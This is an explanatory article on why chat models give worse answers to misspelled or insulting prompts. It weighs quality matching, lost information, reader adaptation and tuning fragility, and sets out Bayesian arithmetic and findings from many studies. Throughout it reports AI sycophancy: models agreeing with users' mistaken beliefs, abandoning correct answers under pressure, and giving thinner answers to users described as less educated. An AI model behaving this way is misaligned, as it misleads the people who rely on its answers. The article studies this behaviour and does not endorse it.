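# Do language models answer sloppy prompts worse because they match the quality of the text?

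## The question and the competing explanations

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that produce text. The quality of a chatbot's answer can depend on how a person writes a question, even when its meaning stays the same.

Suppose three people ask a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. The first writes a tidy sentence, and the chatbot replies that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some of the tablets less effective, warns of a risk to the kidneys, and recommends asking a pharmacist. The second types "is ibuprofin ok w blod presure pills". The third spells everything correctly but begins by calling the chatbot a useless piece of junk. The second and third each get two lines saying that an occasional dose is usually fine, with no warning about the kidneys.

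The case is invented, but researchers have measured similar effects from bad spelling. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 models the same 5,000 English prompts, translated from real Chinese requests at different levels of fluency. Less fluent prompts generally got lower-rated answers. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typos and spacing changes lower models' accuracy by several points, and that Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell about as much as that of openly available models.

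The cause is much less clear. The two most common explanations place it in different stages of a model's training, so those stages are described first.

### How a chat model is made

Developers first train a language model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting it until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from what came before. The result is called a base model. To predict well, the model has to learn more than grammar. As Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model*, a model can't reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 without having picked up how multiplication works.

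A base model has no particular tendency to answer questions. *The many masks LLMs wear*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, gives the example of a base model prompted with "What's the capital of France?" The model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because such questions often come in lists.

The chat format avoids this by laying the text out as a dialogue, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model continues from the assistant's marker, so an answer becomes the most likely continuation. Marks and colleagues describe one early recipe that simply put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request.

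Further training reinforces the habit. In instruction tuning, developers train the base model on examples of instructions and good responses. In preference training, the model writes responses, people or a model of their judgments score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rank responses for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Newer methods combine more signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. A tuned model is one that has gone through instruction tuning, preference training or both.

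Even with the markers, both turns form one stretch of text, and the model predicts the reply from all of it, including the user's misspellings and insults.

### Quality matching and sycophancy

Quality matching means continuing a text at the level of competence the text so far implies, although the model could do better. Careless writing and careless thinking often appear on the same web page, and a model that predicts web pages well would learn this association. On this view, the misspelled ibuprofen question lowers the context quality, which is how competent and careful the text in the prompt appears, and the model gives a worse answer to match. A model that never learned about ibuprofen's effect on the kidneys isn't quality matching when it fails to mention them, because it couldn't have given the better answer.

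One objection to quality matching is that a chat has two speakers, and experts often answer badly spelled questions well. Instruction tuning also gives the model many examples of an assistant replying competently. For quality matching to explain a drop in a tuned model, the user's writing must still affect the quality of the assistant's reply despite that training. This is conceivable. Marks and colleagues argue that a tuned model still predicts what a character called the Assistant would say, and that tuning refines this character. Only an experiment can settle whether bad spelling from the user makes the predicted character less competent.

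Sycophancy means favouring what the user believes or would like to hear over what is correct or useful. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits the popular definition to Sharma and colleagues, who describe a tendency to give responses that match users' beliefs rather than truthful ones. Preference training is the commonly suspected cause, since raters can prefer agreeable answers and a model can learn to give them.

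In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test for sycophancy that requires three conditions. The user must give a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves. The response must shift toward that cue. The shift must also make the response worse, for instance by weakening its factual grounding, its scrutiny of a premise or its coverage of relevant alternatives.

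The misspelled ibuprofen question is hard to fit to this test because it contains no belief to agree with. To call the thin reply sycophantic, one has to argue that the misspelling is a cue that the user wants a quick, reassuring yes, and that the model has learned to give one. Li and colleagues allow implicit cues, so this argument is possible, but it needs its own evidence. The insult fits more easily, because an irritated user plausibly wants a shorter answer, and a model trained to please users might give one.

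Either way, the user gets the same short, soft, incomplete reply. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) faced this ambiguity in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 all scored lower on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, when a short biography described the user as less educated or as a non-native speaker of English. They suggest two possible causes, biases in the training data and raters who know little about a topic and reward answers that confirm what they already believe. The accuracy figures are compatible with both, although biased text could affect a base model, while the raters' habits would enter through preference training.

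Reading the replies more closely may not help much in distinguishing sycophancy from quality matching. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three hypothesised modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text of the responses identified the mode with 57.8% accuracy, yet the model's internal activations separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onward. If modes of sycophancy are this hard to tell apart from the text, sycophancy and quality matching could be too.

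### Lost information, reader adaptation and fragility

The simplest explanation is that information is lost when errors in the prompt hide or change what the person is asking. The misspelling "ibuprofin" does no harm, but a badly mangled drug name may point to a different drug. Zhou and colleagues found that a prompt's content and its mechanics (spelling, punctuation and the like) affected the quality of the answer more than its vocabulary or grammar did. They suspect this is because content and mechanics determine how clearly the request comes across. One of their prompts asks for an email about Chinese cooking. The fluent version says to recommend "a dish", but the least fluent says "a food", so a model could reasonably recommend rice. Human raters gave a sample of the rewritten prompts 4.13 out of 5 for preserved meaning, which suggests that most of the meaning survived, but not all.

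*Brittlebench* also reports that paraphrases did far less damage than typos. The lost-information explanation predicts this, but so does quality matching, because a paraphrase written by a language model is normally clean prose. A correctly spelled insult leaves the question intact, so lost information does little to explain the third person's reply.

Reader adaptation means changing an answer to suit the presumed knowledge or needs of the person asking. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found signs of it inside models. They compared the activations produced by sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those produced by sentences typical of a beginner, which gave them a direction that represents expertise. Pushing the activations of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B toward the expert end raised the reading level of the answers,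 and pushing them the other way lowered it. The prompts stated the user's background outright, so the study doesn't show whether bad spelling affects the same estimate, though it probably does in some cases.

The last candidate explanation is that instruction tuning makes models fragile. The tuned model's competence would depend on the kinds of prompt and response in its tuning data, so an unusual prompt would weaken it, whatever the prompt suggests about the person. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen. Developers assemble tuning data from separate datasets, each with incidental quirks, and the model learns to react to those quirks. For example, when asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

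Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, produced a starker case by adding trivial instructions, such as a ban on commas, to ordinary questions. Seven tuned models lost between 14% and 48% of their comprehensiveness in side-by-side ratings, while the base versions of three of them showed no systematic loss. A request to avoid commas doesn't suggest that the user is ignorant or needs flattering. If typos work the same way, neither quality matching nor sycophancy is needed to explain their effect.

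The evidence on typos is divided. *LANTERN* (2026) found tuned models more resilient to altered prompts than base models on open-ended tasks. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that tuned models often lose at least as many points as their base versions. On a set of school mathematics problems, the scores of tuned Gemma models fell from about 48 to 33 under heavy corruption. Some of the disagreement may arise because tuned models usually start from higher scores and so have more points to lose.

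### When a different answer is a worse one

All five explanations concern a drop in quality, and a difference in style is easy to mistake for one. If the second person's reply says that ibuprofen never affects blood pressure, it is wrong. If it leaves out the kidneys, it is incomplete in a way that could hurt someone. If it covers everything the first reply covered, but in short words and a chatty tone, it may serve the person better. Li and colleagues explicitly exclude purely stylistic adaptation of this kind from sycophancy.

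Length is a poor measure of answer quality. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had a model list the factual claims in each unrestricted answer and check how many also appeared in the restricted one. On average, 49.8% did. When the restriction was a ban on bullet points and lists, the answers kept 89% of their length but only 58% of their claims, so a word count would have missed most of the loss.

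The mismatch can also come from added explanation. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026), models wrote sets of answers that were supposed to grow more complex from one audience level to the next. GPT-5.1 increased the length as intended in 98% of the sets, but increased the amount of information as intended in only 32%. One passage by Claude Sonnet 4.5 grew longer while its information and jargon fell, because the extra words explained a technical term in simple language, which a beginner might well prefer.

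A single overall score obscures these distinctions. Zhou and colleagues mainly measured quality by instructing a judge model to rate answers holistically from one to five. A lower rating might reflect errors or a plain answer that the judge model rated as thin. Their results on style are more specific. The answers did not reproduce the prompts' misspellings, but prompts with weaker vocabulary and organisation got answers that were weaker in the same respects. This looks like quality matching, but it also looks like how a considerate writer would adapt to a reader with limited English.

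### An unsettled cause, and different repairs

*The base model lens*, an online post, argues that many baffling errors by chat models are habits from pretraining that later training failed to suppress, as when a model gives the memorised answer to a famous riddle even though the riddle has been altered. The post is openly less confident that pretraining explains why models tend to match the language and register of a prompt. It says this could easily come from later training or from a sycophantic pursuit of reward, but calls it "equally plausible" that base models are used to language and register staying constant through a text, including in dialogues, and carry the habit over.

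The post includes no experiment that tests between them. It is also about register, and a model can use slang without getting its facts wrong, so anyone who cites the post in support of quality matching would still need to argue that models match the quality of a prompt as well as its register.

Users can easily try a cleaner prompt without knowing the cause, but the best fix may depend on it. If errors in the prompt obscure information, correcting them should be enough. If the model is adapting its answer to the reader it infers from the prompt, stating one's background or asking for full detail may do more than correcting the spelling.

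Developers have more at stake. If quality matching is the cause, they would need to change the pretraining data or use tuning to break the link between careless questions and careless replies. Changing pretraining data can change an assistant's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the material about AI systems, and Marks and colleagues cite a finding that more descriptions of malign AI in pretraining lead to a more malign assistant. But pretraining is expensive, so a developer would want to be fairly sure of the diagnosis first. If fragility is the cause, developers would need more varied prompts in the tuning data, which is much cheaper.

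Sycophancy appears to stem from the reward used in training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and the company withdrew the update within days. Its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes a narrower fix that splits the reward into terms that each target one failure, such as giving way when someone asserts authority or ignoring the evidence supplied. Neither of those failures involves spelling, so a model could avoid both and still leave the kidneys out of its answer to the second person.

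## How a text predictor picks up quality from its context

A base model learns to predict text, which is a different task from telling the truth. Its predictions can therefore match the quality of the text so far, even when that means leaving out information it learned in training.

### The simulator account

The best-known version of this idea comes from *Simulators*, an essay published in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, by a writer using the name Janus. As the blog Astral Codex Ten summarises the essay, earlier writers on AI safety had imagined agents with their own goals, genies that carry out orders, and oracles that answer questions. Janus argued that OpenAI's GPT models were none of these, because they only continue text. Such a model continues the opening of a romance novel as a romance novelist would, and supplies Darth Vader's lines in a conversation with him.

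According to the simulator account, a base model imitates whatever process probably produced the text in front of it. That process is usually a person, and people vary in how much they know. A model that is excellent at prediction can still give a wrong answer, because predicting an ignorant writer correctly means making the mistakes that writer would make. The model's own ability only limits how competent a writer it can imitate.

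Astral Codex Ten retells Janus's anecdote about a user who asked a model a question and got a stupid answer. The user then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it, and the reply was much better. The model had the knowledge both times, but on the simulator account, the original prompt looked like part of an ordinary text about the question, while the new one looked like part of a text in which somebody clever answers it. A single anecdote can't rule out luck, though, since the same prompt can produce different answers on different tries.

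People who used GPT-3 in 2020 and 2021 had already arrived at similar ideas by trial and error. They kept typos out of their prompts because they thought the model would take typos as a sign of a poor writer and continue writing poorly. They also wrote questions as conversations between a student and a teacher, or introduced a famous scientist who then gave the answer. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-3 could do better with no worked examples in the prompt than with several. They suggested that examples mainly help a model locate a task it has already learned. If that is right, a model may answer badly only because the prompt suggested the wrong kind of text.

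In one prominent example, GPT-3 reportedly sorted numbers more reliably when the prompt looked like a Python tutorial and ended just before the output of a sort function, because such text nearly always contains a correctly sorted list. The example hasn't held up well. In a later rerun on davinci-002, another OpenAI base model, accuracy on lists of ten numbers was about 60% with both the Python framing and a plain request, and about 25% with a prompt containing 32 solved examples. On the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, the differences disappeared. So a prompt can hide an ability that the model has, but the rerun doesn't support the more specific idea that models continue competent-looking text more competently.

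### Putting numbers on it

The account is easier to test as a formula. Let q stand for the quality level of the writer. Then:

P(continuation | prompt) = Σ_q P(continuation | q, prompt) × P(q | prompt)

For each quality level, the predictor's rule multiplies the probability that a writer of that level would continue the text this way by the probability that the prompt comes from such a writer. Adding up the results gives the probability of the continuation.

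The formula is true for any way of sorting writers into levels, so no experiment could refute it. But an experiment could refute either of two claims about its parts, that bad writing in the prompt moves P(q | prompt) toward the lower levels and that the continuations at those levels are worse.

Suppose there are only two kinds of writer. Careful ones make up 70% and answer a certain type of question correctly 90% of the time. Careless ones make up the other 30% and are right 50% of the time. Before the prompt gives any clue about which kind is writing, the expected accuracy is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50%, or 78%.

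If the prompt contains a spelling error of a kind that is five times as common in careless text, Bayes' rule divides the odds that the writer is careful by five, from 7:3 to 7:15. The probability of a careful writer is then about 32%, and expected accuracy falls to about 63%. A second error, if it is independent evidence, divides the odds by five again and lowers expected accuracy to about 53%. The model's knowledge has not changed, but its predictions now give more weight to careless writers.

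The table repeats the calculation with other invented numbers. The prior is the share of careful writers before the errors appear, and the ratio is how many times more common the error is in careless text than in careful text.

| Errors in the prompt | Prior 0.7, ratio 5 | Prior 0.7, ratio 2 | Prior 0.99, ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.0% | 78.0% | 89.6% |
| 1 | 62.7% | 71.5% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 53.4% | 64.7% | 81.9% |
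| 3 | 50.7% | 59.0% | 67.7% |

The last column is a guess at what tuning might do. If nearly every reply in the tuning data is competent, the model starts out assigning a probability close to 1 to the assistant being competent, and one typo lowers its accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. A fourth error, however, would bring accuracy down to about 55%. Someone who tested only one typo per prompt could therefore wrongly conclude that a tuned model doesn't match quality.

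The table probably exaggerates the effect of the later errors. Someone typing on a phone makes several mistakes in a row however much they know about medicine, so a fourth typo adds little evidence about their knowledge beyond the first three.

The ratio of 2 could describe a weaker model that has learned only part of the association between misspelling and ignorance. A better predictor trained on the same text would come closer to the true ratio, and if that is 5, its accuracy would fall further. A more capable base model might therefore imitate bad writing more faithfully. But it should also be better at identifying where the association fails, such as in a text message from a doctor.

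Some larger models do worse than smaller ones for a related reason. Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Problem of Strong Priors in LMs with Context Extrapolation*, review cases where a familiar pattern overrides the instructions, and where larger models were more likely to repeat popular misconceptions. They also cite a follow-up on eleven tasks where larger models had done worse. Only four of those tasks still showed this pattern when models of up to 540 billion parameters were included. Larger models can therefore do worse, but this is unusual, and spelling wasn't the cause in the cases they describe.

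The formula gives probabilities, and what the user sees depends on how the software chooses among them. Chatbots often favour the most probable tokens. In the example above, the right answer never falls below 50%, so a system that always chose the most probable answer would get every question right despite the typos. It would go wrong only where careless writers share a particular mistake. Suppose careless writers are right 20% of the time and otherwise all repeat the same myth, while careful writers are still right 90% of the time. One error in the prompt then lowers the probability of the right answer from 69% to 42%, and the myth becomes the most probable answer. On this reasoning, quality matching should do the most damage on questions with a popular wrong answer. Favouring probable tokens may also explain why the replies that Zhou and colleagues collected did not copy the prompts' misspellings,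 since any particular misspelling is improbable even in careless text.

### The question and the answer have different authors

Everything so far assumes that the person who made the spelling mistake also writes the continuation. That holds when a base model continues somebody's essay. In a chat, the user makes the mistake but the assistant writes the answer, so the typos are direct evidence only about the user.

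Typos can affect the answer only if quality is correlated across turns in the training data, so that sloppy questions tend to come before sloppy replies. The stronger the correlation, the larger the effect. Suppose a careful question gets a careful reply 75% of the time and a careless question gets one 60% of the time. With the same prior of 0.7 and a ratio of 5, expected accuracy starts at 78.2% and one typo lowers it to 75.9%. The loss is about two points instead of 15 because a careless user is now only somewhat less likely to get a careful reply. Additional typos could not lower expected accuracy below 74%, the figure for a user who is certainly careless.

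There are decent reasons to expect the quality of a question to correlate somewhat with the quality of its answer. The two usually appear on the same website, and websites differ in how much their users know. Experts may skip questions that look tedious to read. In much question-and-answer text, such as quizzes and pages of frequently asked questions, the same person wrote both parts, so a misspelled question is evidence about the quality of the answer.

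There are also reasons to expect sloppy prompts to have little effect, or even the opposite one. On technical support forums, confused beginners write badly and experienced volunteers answer them well. If careless questions drew more careful replies than other questions did, the formula would predict that typos improve the answer. Researchers could count which pattern is more common in the training data of models that make it public.

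Tuning changes the correlation too. If the tuning data include many sloppy questions with excellent answers, the model has direct evidence that the user's spelling doesn't matter. If the data contain mostly tidy questions, the model learns that the assistant answers tidy questions well, but for untidy ones it may fall back on what it learned from the web. Quality matching is hard to tell apart from fragility here, since both predict worse answers to prompts unlike those in the tuning data. But quality matching predicts the kind of answer a careless person would give, while a fragile model could fail in any way.

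### What hostile threads would imply

Online, a hostile message tends to get a hostile reply, a curt one, or none. A base model that has learned this should turn rude or brief when a user insults it. It should also get more facts wrong only if hostile threads contain less accurate information than polite ones. That seems likely for the comments under a news story, but some programming mailing lists have been famous for both rudeness and expertise.

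Tuning would then suppress the rudeness, since raters would mark down an assistant that insults its users. Brevity is a less obvious failure and might survive. That would fit the third person's reply in the ibuprofen example, which was civil and two lines long.

Some insults could lower accuracy more directly. The third person called the chatbot a useless piece of junk. In ordinary text, when one character calls another useless, there is a fair chance that the other has been giving bad answers. The insult is therefore evidence about the assistant's competence, even though the user and the assistant are different authors. If this matters, "you are always wrong" should lower accuracy more than an equally nasty remark about the user's pharmacist.

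### Experiments that label quality during pretraining

Sloppy pages differ from careful ones in subject, length, age and much else, so a correlation between bad prompts and bad continuations doesn't show that low quality itself causes the bad continuations. Researchers can get closer to the cause by labeling the training text and, after training, changing only the label in the prompt.

The 2019 model CTRL was trained on documents that each began with a code for their source, such as the website they came from. Users could then steer the model by choosing a code. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes CTRL and later models trained with quality scores instead of sources. Prompting those later models with a high score produced text that people preferred.

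Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, ran a more controlled version. They trained a model with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on text with a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, depending on how toxic the sentence was. When started with the "good" marker, the model produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without markers. The markers let the model keep toxic text separate from everything else without losing performance on general language tests.

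The result shows that a predictor can learn both good and bad writing and produce whichever fits the context, which is the central claim of the simulator account. But toxicity is a surface feature, and a model can leave out swear words without knowing anything about the subject. The paper's programming task also measured a surface feature, since it scored code on whether it followed a Python style guide, not on whether it worked. Korbak and colleagues do note that models given low-quality code tend to write more of it, citing earlier work on OpenAI's Codex.

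They also tried training a model normally and adding the markers only at a later stage. This reduced toxicity much less than using the markers from the start. If quality matching is equally hard to train away, some of it could survive instruction tuning. But the models were very small, and the later stage was nothing like the preference training used for modern chatbots.

There is much weaker evidence that cues for quality make answers more correct. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. For one model, they labelled 90% of the text with a score for educational quality from 0 to 5. They gave this model nine standard tests, with and without "Quality Score: 5" in front. Adding the label raised average accuracy from 46.6% to 47.0%, while a model trained without labels scored 46.7%.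 Most of the small gain came from one test of common sense, on which the model trained with labels did worse than the other model with or without the label in front.

This result is only weak evidence against quality matching. The web pages came from a collection chosen for its quality, so few of the low-scoring pages can have been truly bad writing. A model of this size also gives few good answers to begin with, so its performance had little room to fall. It scored about 32% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, where guessing would get 25%. Finally, the test compared a top score with no score. Quality matching is mainly a claim about what happens after a bad signal, so the informative comparison would have been between a score of 5 and a score of 0.

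Fan and colleagues found that quality scores did not speed up training, while full web addresses did. A model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the test results that the ordinary model reached after 100 billion. Quality scores may not have helped because the model can already infer a page's quality from a sentence or two, which would fit the simulator account. It is equally possible that knowing a page's educational quality doesn't help much in predicting the next word.

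There is better evidence that models infer hidden properties of a text from the text itself. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) used artificial languages, so the researchers knew which hidden rules had produced each document. Models trained with labels naming those rules were worse at inferring them from a short prompt than models trained without labels, but caught up when the prompt was longer. So ordinary pretraining teaches a model to infer what sort of source it is reading, and more text makes the inference easier. If models infer a writer's skill in the same way, a long sloppy prompt should have more effect than a short one. None of these experiments varied spelling, so it is still an assumption that they do.

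### Does the simulator account explain too much?

A common complaint is that the account can explain any result, because some writer would have written almost any reply. If a misspelled question gets a bad answer, the model was imitating a careless writer, and if it gets a good one, the model was imitating a patient expert helping a beginner.

The complaint is fair when people apply the account after seeing the result. It has less force against the formula, because researchers can estimate its parts beforehand. They could measure how often misspelled questions in a public training set get wrong answers, calculate the drop in accuracy this implies, and then test the model. If misspelled questions got good answers in the training data and the model still did worse on them, quality matching would be the wrong explanation for that model.

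Some people object to the word "imitate" because predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Anyone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model that sees only the product has to factorise it to predict what comes next. Training therefore pushes a model beyond the abilities of the people whose writing it learned from, which is a good reason to doubt that it can only be as clever as they are. This objection is compatible with quality matching, which assumes that the model could do better than the writer it is predicting.

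Some object that a model need not contain anything resembling a simulated author, and defenders of the account mostly agree. They use "simulation" to mean that the model adds one token at a time, rereading the text before each, so that the text develops much as it would if a certain kind of person were writing it. For the formula to be useful, the model's predictions only have to behave like those of a mixture of writers. Fuentes and Mueller found a direction for expertise in two models' activations, which suggests that models sometimes do represent something about the writer internally, but the argument doesn't depend on this.

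With the account this modest, simpler explanations become plausible alternatives. Douglas and colleagues also treat a model as a mixture, but of two predictions instead of many writers. One prediction is based on the whole prompt and the other on the nearby words, and the second sometimes dominates. They told GPT-2 to write the alphabet without H and supplied the letters A to G, but it still gave H a higher probability than I. To correct this, they ran the model again without the instruction, measured how the instruction had changed its predictions, and amplified that change. GPT-2 then gave I the higher probability. Across eleven models and four tasks, the method beat the ordinary output in 41 of 44 combinations.

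This shows that models often have a better answer available than the one they give, which quality matching also requires. But it suggests a different reason for a bad answer to a bad prompt. Perhaps the misspelled words resemble the wording of pages where a myth appears, and that wording alone leads the model to repeat the myth. The two explanations predict different results when the mistakes are far from the question. A misspelled paragraph about the weather, placed before a question about ibuprofen, would worsen the answer if the model matches the writer's quality, but would have little effect if the model responds only to wording associated with the myth.

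The formula is most doubtful for tuned models. Astral Codex Ten describes ChatGPT much as Marks and colleagues describe tuned models, as a simulator now restricted to a single character. On this view, tuning changes only the prior in the formula. That is a reasonable description of instruction tuning, which is still training on text. Preference training rewards whole responses, and its result matches a change of prior only under special conditions, including a much stronger penalty for departing from the base model than laboratories have described. For a tuned model, then, the formula is a useful guess, and a failed prediction could mean either that the model doesn't match quality or that it no longer behaves much like a predictor.

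### What quality matching predicts

The predictions below follow from the formula and the argument about different authors. Some of them also fit other explanations, so a convincing case would need several of them to hold.

- Base models should show the effect. Since it comes from pretraining, it should be present before any tuning, at least on questions that the model can answer well when the prompt is clean.
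- Harmless errors should still do damage. "Ibuprofin" leaves no doubt about the drug, yet it should lower the quality of the answer. So should mistakes in an unrelated paragraph before the question.
- Some errors should matter more than others that are equally hard to read. Mistakes typical of people who don't know the subject should cost more than missing capitals, which experts leave out all the time.
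- The loss should grow with the number of errors and then level off. In a tuned model it may be almost invisible for the first error or two.
- Errors in the assistant's own earlier replies should do more harm than errors in the user's messages, because they are direct evidence about the writer of the next reply.
- The wrong answers should be the ones that careless people give, such as popular myths. Random or garbled mistakes would suggest fragility.
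- Strong evidence that the answerer is competent should undo much of the damage. If the prompt presents the reply as a pharmacist's, the user's spelling should matter less, although the misspelled words are still there.
- The loss should not depend on pleasing anyone. It should appear when the user has expressed no opinion or mood that the model could play up to, which is where sycophancy has least to work with.
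- Changing the training data should change the effect. A model trained on text in which badly written questions regularly get expert answers should lose less accuracy on badly written questions than one trained on the same answers with the questions tidied up.

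## What sycophancy predicts, and where it comes from

A model that only predicts text can match the quality of its prompt. Sycophancy also requires a tendency to please people, and the usual explanation for that tendency is preference training.

### How preference training can reward agreement

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "Ibuprofen is fine with my blood pressure tablets, right?" The model produces two answers. One says yes, and the other explains politely that it may not be. A rater picks the better answer, and raters do the same for many thousands of other pairs.

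Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to score answers in a way that predicts the raters' choices. In the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If raters pick the answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score the agreeing answer about 0.41 higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40). The raters may have liked its friendlier tone or shared the user's mistake, without meaning to reward agreement.

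Finally, developers train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step, in which the result has a simple form:

P_after(answer) ∝ P_before(answer) × e^(β × r)

Here β is how strongly training optimizes for the score. If the model agreed with the mistaken user 30% of the time beforehand, that rises to 39% with β at 1, 76% with β at 5, and 96% with β at 10, so a slight preference among raters turns into almost constant agreement. If raters had instead picked the correction 60% of the time, a β of 5 would have cut agreement from 30% to about 5%. A model that agreed only 1% of the time beforehand reaches just 7% with β at 5, so firm knowledge gives some protection.

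To test whether reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken belief to factual questions, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several new answers made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. The mechanism therefore works as described, but on most prompts it reduced agreement with the mistaken belief.

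### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known early evidence about raters in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then estimated how much each feature raised the chance that raters preferred a response. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was among the best predictors. But no single feature shifted that chance by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

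They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a correction 95% of the time, but the comparison was uneven, because the agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts and the correction came with no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, though on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

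As Claude 2 was trained against this reward model with reinforcement learning, it increasingly fitted its feedback to the user's taste and repeated the user's mistakes. But some kinds of sycophancy declined when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

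More recent work has weakened the claim that raters simply like agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often right, because many users' claims are true. In the three preference datasets they studied, the preferred response was the more agreeable one more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. These margins were often largest where the user deserved agreement.

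There were exceptions. On false claims about moral and personal matters, the margin was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models, but slightly negative in Community Alignment, a dataset collected from annotators in five countries to capture diverse values. How much raters prefer agreement seems to depend heavily on who they are and what they have been asked to do.

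AI judges, which developers also use in place of human raters, can introduce a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values because judges applying them tended to favour sycophantic answers, then had Claude Opus write grading instructions for them. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. A small Llama model trained under such instructions wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite value.

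Preference training can increase sycophancy even when the data contain no examples of it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish its training data and a checkpoint from each stage. When a user challenged a correct answer, the model switched to a wrong one 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time after it. The researchers found no cases in the preference data where an assistant wrongly gave way.

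They traced most of the increase to the models that had written the responses. In almost half of the data, a large Qwen model wrote every preferred response and a small one wrote every rejected response. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give way under pressure. Training on those pairs alone raised OLMo's rate to 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's responses were preferred, lowered it to 0.6%.

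This did not require raters to like agreement. Models could in principle pick up other habits the same way, including giving thin answers to careless questions.

### Are base models already sycophantic?

If sycophancy comes only from preference training, base models should show none, so any drop in the quality of their answers to sloppy prompts would need another explanation. But researchers have disagreed for years about whether base models are sycophantic.

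Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, trace the disagreement to 2022, when Perez and colleagues tested Anthropic models on questions in which users described themselves and their views before asking which of two positions was better. Large models strongly tended to take the user's side even before preference training, which made little difference. Perez and colleagues suggested that the models had learned this from internet discussions between like-minded people. Wei and colleagues later found similar behaviour in Google's larger PaLM base models, and instruction tuning increased it.

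The blogger nostalgebraist found the zero-step result odd, since nothing in the prompt indicates that the assistant shares the user's opinions. In a 2023 post, nostalgebraist reran the questions about language-processing research on OpenAI's models. The base models agreed with the user about half the time, the rate expected by chance, while the tuned models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 agreed about 90% of the time or more. Tuning alone doesn't explain the difference, because the earlier tuned model text-davinci-001 agreed only about 60% of the time.

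The difference between the Anthropic and OpenAI results doesn't seem to come from an extra training step that Anthropic had used in earlier work. That step trained the starting model to behave as if it had just read sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, which could well make it agreeable. One reply suggested that Anthropic's zero-step model had been through this step and so wasn't a true base model, but Ethan Perez, when asked, said the paper had not used it. The prompt's wording also explains little of the difference, since adding Anthropic's lead-in, "I believe the best answer is", moved one large OpenAI base model only from about 54% to 57%. The difference may come from the text the two companies' models learned from.

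Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, following three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through each stage of training. On the questions from Perez and colleagues, the base versions took the user's side 71–72% of the time, which is between the two earlier results. The finished models did so 92–94% of the time.

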